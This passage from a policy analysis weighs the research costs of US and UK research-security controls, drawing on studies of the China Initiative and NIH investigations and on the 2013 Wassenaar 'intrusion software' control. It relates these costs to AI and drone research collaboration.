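- Lost talent. A student who would have trained drone policies in California goes to Toronto, or leaves research.
- Lost sight of foreign advances. The American team no longer hears what the partner's laboratory tried last month and what went wrong.
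- Foreign science built up in response. The partner trains its own specialists and finds other collaborators, so it needs American help less the next time.

### Refused and abandoned projects

Outright refusals are fairly rare. Britain, for example, rejects about 3% of ATAS applications. Far more researchers could be staying away by choice. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) counts only 77 cases under the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to early 2022. But many more scientists changed their plans. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of the scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration there early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, which 61% gave, was that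 they wanted to keep their distance because of the China Initiative.

If the 61% refers to the scientists who had pulled out, about one in ten of those with Chinese projects stopped a project because of the initiative. About 99,000 American researchers collaborated with Chinese colleagues in 2018, so one in ten would be nearly 10,000 people, or more than 120 for every case prosecutors brought. This estimate is rough because the survey covered top universities, whose staff may have been unusually exposed.

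An unclear rule can deter people it does not cover. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that some American universities told staff to be more careful after the Section 1286 list grew in July. Researchers did not know whether a past job, an informal exchange or a joint paper would count as collaboration. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute told the newspaper that universities might also avoid unlisted Chinese partners, in case officials listed them later. China Daily is state-run and chose critics of the policy as sources, but the Pentagon's own account of its August audits supports Simon's point: some universities did end partnerships with unlisted institutions.

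The latest British evidence is a University of Manchester team's finding that heightened security measures can put academics off working with foreign colleagues. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) reports the finding, which the team published in September ahead of a government strategy. The University of Manchester's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes a seven-month plan to use publication records to find UK academics who collaborate internationally, survey them on a large scale and interview some of them in depth. Britain's national research funder paid for the work.

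Interviews can uncover projects that never reached a grant application and so appear in no database. But a sample of people with foreign co-authors leaves out anyone who gave up on foreign collaboration before publishing, and academics who resent the rules may be more likely to answer a survey about them. The method also has no comparison group, so it can show that some academics hold back, and why, but not how much research Britain has lost.

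### Compliance work

The clearest estimate of compliance costs comes from the Netherlands, where the education ministry's figures for its withdrawn screening bill add up to nearly €2 million per institution over the first five years. That total excludes the time researchers would spend waiting for a screening decision.

*Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that universities bear most of the burden while the government gives them ambiguous guidance. It calls on the government to lower these costs and compensate universities for them. Compensation would also give ministers a reason to keep the rules narrow, because the government would share the cost of broader ones.

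Times Higher Education's *Academics’ time increasingly taken up with research security* (2024) reports that 58% of 380 researchers and university staff surveyed in 70 countries thought they would spend more time on research security in five years. People with strong feelings about the subject were probably more likely to respond, and this figure reflects expectations rather than recorded hours.

A broad control on AI could require universities to separate people by nationality, as well as complete paperwork. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) cites a 2021 report that foreign nationals made up 72% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at American universities. If the government controlled a wide range of advanced AI, the deemed-export rule could require licences for many of these students. Universities could instead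 restrict laboratories to students of certain nationalities, but Brookings considers this impractical for most of them. It predicts that they would have to cut back their AI research dramatically.

That prediction is too strong for ordinary university research, because the fundamental research exemption would still cover results meant for publication. It is more plausible for controlled inputs, such as a restricted model or the cloud computing that Brookings mainly wrote about, because the exemption does not cover those inputs.

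### The China Initiative and Chinese researchers

The best studies of lost output use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much one group changed after a policy began, then subtract the change in a similar group that the policy did not affect:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Suppose two groups of scientists each receive 100 citations a year before a policy affects one of them. Afterwards, the affected group receives 118 a year and the comparison group 124. The estimated effect of the policy is 18 − 24, or −6 citations a year. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

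Aghion and colleagues compared two groups of researchers in China, based on their publications from 2008 to 2012. The first group was 23,662 researchers who relied heavily on American co-authors and had none in Europe, and the second was 17,858 who relied heavily on European co-authors and had none in America. The study followed both groups from 2013 to 2021 and adjusted for differences in field, seniority and earlier output.

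After 2018, the group with American ties received 6% fewer citations than it otherwise would have, and published about 9% fewer papers in the top 5% of journals. The total number of papers fell only slightly. The losses were largest for the most productive researchers, in fields that Americans dominate, and when the American co-author had played a leading role.

The researchers in China became less likely to publish with a new or recent American co-author and slightly more likely to publish with one they had known for over five years. They replaced their lost partners with new collaborators outside the United States, but the average quality of their co-authors, measured by publication and citation records, fell.

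Losing an American co-author also did more damage than that person's share of the work would suggest. On a four-author paper, that share might be a quarter, but for top journals Aghion and colleagues found a loss four times as large, as if the whole paper had depended on the American.

This result supports both sides of the argument about safeguards. It means that broad restrictions destroy good research, but it also suggests that foreign partners gain something from collaboration that they do not get from reading papers, as supporters of safeguards assume. But Flynn and colleagues found little or no decline in output among China-based researchers who had relied on American science. The two results could both hold if the restrictions cut researchers off from colleagues but not from journals.

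The national effect is less certain. Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that without the shock, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of the 60,000 they did publish. The estimated loss across all journals was only 4%. The calculation applies results from a selected group to everyone with American partners. That group excluded researchers with strong ties to both America and Europe, who had better records on average. Aghion and colleagues also note that a similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect.

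When controls lead a Chinese laboratory to publish fewer papers, world science loses, including American researchers who would have read some of them. But an official who wants to slow China's progress may regard that loss as a success. For estimating the cost to the United States alone, the more important studies measure what happened to scientists working there.

### The NIH investigations and American researchers

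Starting in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigated whether scientists it funded had hidden foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that these investigations harmed the productivity of American scientists. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, followed more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with colleagues in China with those whose foreign colleagues were in other countries.

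The first group's output declined relative to the second's, most clearly when the team counted citations as well as papers. ABC 17 News, an American local news site, reported a 10% fall in citation impact. The decline was sharper in fields that had more NIH funding and more US–China collaboration before the investigations. This would be expected if the investigations caused the decline, because those fields had the most funding and collaboration to lose.

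Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports that, in the more affected fields, the United States and China both published less relative to the rest of the world in 2019 and 2020. Scientists told interviewers they were reluctant to start or continue work with Chinese partners and had lost access to people, laboratories and equipment.

The NIH later accepted part of this criticism. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politics of health research, reports that NIH director Monica Bertagnolli acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created a difficult climate for Asian and Asian American researchers. She did not say the investigations were unjustified.

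### Students and researchers who went elsewhere

Flynn and colleagues studied careers as well as papers. They collected public CVs from ORCID, a website where academics post their education and jobs, and used software to infer from names who was ethnically Chinese. One data set covered 129,223 people who began science and engineering doctorates between 2008 and 2019. The team compared outcomes before and after 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to worsen, using a separate comparison group for each outcome.

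Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme. Those who enrolled became 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8–11% less productive, and 10% more likely to stop publishing.

Formal rules cannot explain all of this. Many of the changes began around 2016, before the main restrictions, and they affected ethnically Chinese scientists from countries other than China. Applications and enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were responding to perceived hostility. If so, narrowing the rules would recover only part of the loss, and a carelessly worded new rule could deter many people it does not legally cover.

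A survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities found similar fears. Many had considered leaving the country or giving up on federal grants, according to ABC 17 News. R&D World reports that in what appears to be the same study, published in 2023, 65% were worried about collaborating with China, and 86% said it was harder to recruit international students than five years earlier.

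Simon (2026) argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that a more closed system would need large new investments to replace the graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and laboratory work that openness had supplied. Simon finds little evidence that the United States is investing on that scale.

### What the studies measure about AI

None of these estimates isolates AI:

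| Study | Fields | Who was affected | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | 16 fields, including computer science | Researchers in China with American co-authors | Researchers in China with European co-authors | Citations down 6%, top-journal papers down about 9% |
| Jia and colleagues | Mostly life sciences | US scientists with collaborators in China | US scientists with collaborators in other countries | Citation impact down 10% |
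| Flynn and colleagues | Science and engineering | Ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Chosen separately for each outcome | Productivity down 8–11% |

Losing talent might hurt AI research more than these fields, because AI research depends heavily on foreign graduate students. But losing a partner might hurt it less, since a drone laboratory can still download code and simulators, whereas a biologist may lose access to samples and machines.

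The main evidence on AI itself comes from papers written jointly by Chinese and US researchers. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), by Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues, analysed about 5 million AI papers and more than 350,000 AI scientists. Because stronger teams may attract more foreign partners, the study matched joint papers with comparable papers from each country alone, and still found that the joint papers had more impact.

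Matching removes only the differences recorded in the data. Two teams of the same size and standing can start with ideas of different quality, and a good idea makes it easier to recruit a partner abroad. The study is therefore good evidence that US–China teams produce influential AI research, but much weaker evidence of how much worse the same people would have done apart.

### Citations, the pandemic and other explanations

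Difference-in-differences handles the problem of stronger teams better than matching does, because it measures changes in the same groups over time. If scientists with foreign partners were always better, their advantage would be present both before and after the policy and would cancel out. Another change that coincided with the policy and affected one group more than the other would still bias the estimate.

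The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation, since Aghion and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both use data up to 2021. China closed its borders to most visitors in 2020, which made it harder to work with Europeans as well as Americans, so much of the disruption should cancel out in the comparison by Aghion and colleagues. It is a bigger problem for Jia and colleagues, whose comparison group had partners in countries that reopened sooner. However, the fall in publications that Stanford SCCEI describes had already begun in 2019. The pandemic is even less likely to have affected the result on doctoral enrolment, because Flynn and colleagues counted only students who started by 2019.

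Changes in citation habits could also distort the results. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began to cite American research less, especially recent work at the frontier. American scientists with Chinese partners probably have more readers in China, so they could lose citations even if their work was as good as before. This may explain part of the 10% fall. The fall in top-journal papers is better evidence of a real loss, although a well-known American co-author may help a paper get into one of those journals.

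These studies also measure the effects of several policies at once. Aghion and colleagues use the China Initiative as a label for all the American restrictions of 2018, and the period that Flynn and colleagues study includes a trade war and hostile political speeches. Nobody has measured the effect of a subfield label or a licence requirement on AI research. The estimates therefore indicate how much a broad, threatening campaign can harm research, and a narrow, clearly worded rule could do much less harm.

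### Foreign advances and foreign capacity

American researchers also need to know what others can do. The Quincy Institute says that during the early Cold War and the space race, the United States kept some channels open partly to see what the Soviet Union could do. It also notes that China now produces almost twice the American share of the world's scientific articles, so American researchers would miss more if they lost contact with Chinese researchers.

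The measured loss so far is small. Flynn and colleagues found that American scientists, on average, cited Chinese research as often as before. But ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States cited it less, and they are the most likely to read work published only in Chinese or hear about it from former classmates. Citations also don't measure the loss of unpublished knowledge, such as which approach a laboratory has just abandoned. An American drone team would learn that only from a joint project.

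It is harder to establish whether restrictions strengthen foreign science. The Strategist reports that Chinese researchers turned to other partners as work with Americans declined. Fred Teng, who runs a group that promotes US-China ties, told China Daily that China would probably respond to the longer Pentagon list by expanding its research capacity and deepening links elsewhere. But China was already doing both before 2018, and Aghion and colleagues found that its upward trend in top publications continued despite the shock. The restrictions may have given China another reason to become self-sufficient without changing the outcome much.

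### The 2013 control on "intrusion software"

The clearest example of a control that accidentally covered ordinary research comes from computer security. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to its common list. Member states wanted to control the companies selling commercial spyware, which investigators had found on the devices of activists and journalists in countries including Bahrain and Morocco.

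The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to either extract or change data, or change the normal path of a running program so that it carried out instructions from outside.

States controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. These controls were meant to cover the spyware companies' control centres and expertise. States left intrusion software itself uncontrolled because anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might otherwise have needed a licence.

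The definition also described routine security research. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove that an attacker could use it. The exploit fit the definition because it gets past the browser's protections and makes the browser run instructions from outside. If the researcher then explained the exploit privately to the browser company's engineers in another country, that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

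Publishing the exploit was exempt, so a researcher could post an attack online without a licence but might need one to warn the company privately so that it could fix the flaw first. American law has the same drawback in how it treats a withheld drone policy.

The EU brought the control into force at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version, which would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. The proposal received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Researchers objected that licences take weeks to obtain, while a serious flaw may need a fix within hours. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders by email, in shared databases and in person. Companies that test their clients' networks objected that their tools also generate exploits.

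The rule affected behaviour even where nobody enforced it. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications of moving exploits across borders. Such contests pay researchers to report flaws to manufacturers, so fewer contests can leave more flaws unfixed.

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. They agreed on only minor changes in 2016 and made the important ones in December 2017. The new text exempted technology exchanged for responding to a cyberattack or for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it. It also changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which describes spyware systems much more closely. The American version took effect in March 2022.

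The original control had some use. In 2016 Italy used its licensing powers to withdraw a broad export licence it had granted the spyware company Hacking Team only a year earlier. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. The 2017 amendment kept the powers used in both cases.

The drafters' mistake was to define a technique that attackers and defenders both use. They fixed it by naming an activity and its purpose, so that sending an exploit to a spyware customer required a licence but sending the same exploit to an engineer who would fix the flaw did not. An entry for software that flies past obstacles without satellite positioning would have the same weakness. If the American team found that its policy failed to detect thin branches, it might need a licence to explain the fault to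 a partner already flying a version of that policy. A clause exempting information exchanged to fix safety faults would prevent this.

Officials could also have found the problem earlier by asking a working researcher to list everything they send abroad in a typical month and a lawyer to mark what the new wording covered. This would have taken days, while the correction took four years because all the member states had to agree. A national rule is easier to correct, which is a reason to try new wording nationally before proposing it for a common list.

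### The case that the costs are modest

Defenders of controls can point out that most research involves no restricted partner. Digital Science (2026) examined more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged American federal funding. Only 2% of the researchers held both an American post and one at an organisation on a restricted list in the same year. The share of papers with such an affiliation fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025.

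These figures suggest that a rule about restricted organisations would not affect most scientists. But the analysis covers about 1.9 million researchers, so 2% could still mean around 38,000 people. The figure also misses many collaborations, because people can write a joint paper without anyone holding two posts. And the 30% fall may include worthwhile projects that researchers dropped. Digital Science also found a gap in existing checks, because nearly half of the researchers with both kinds of affiliation held the American one for two years or less. It recommends closer scrutiny of sensitive research, without wider limits on collaboration.

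Other partners can make up for part of the loss. Chinese researchers replaced their American co-authors, though with weaker ones, and many Chinese students who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries. A student who chooses Canada or Britain instead still goes to an American ally. A government that cared about the strength of the whole alliance would count that as a smaller loss than one that cared only about its own laboratories.

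However, replacement takes time. Britta Glennon of the University of Pennsylvania, one of the researchers behind the study of Chinese students, told R&D World that a large body of work shows lasting damage to researchers' productivity when they lose a collaborator. RUSI describes a British plan to cooperate with China in climate science, astronomy, health and agriculture, which might limit the damage in those fields but would not help a drone laboratory.

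The strongest reply to these studies is that they leave out the transfers that restrictions prevent. If a restriction stopped an army from getting an unpublished flight-control policy, no database of papers would record it, so a complete comparison would also need evidence of those prevented transfers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, accepts that restricting China's access to advanced research may be desirable for national security whatever the wider effects, but asks policymakers to consider the harm to American science.

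A restriction is much more likely to have these unrecorded benefits when it covers a private flight policy than when it covers conversations about PPO, but the lost students and abandoned projects harm research just as much in either case.
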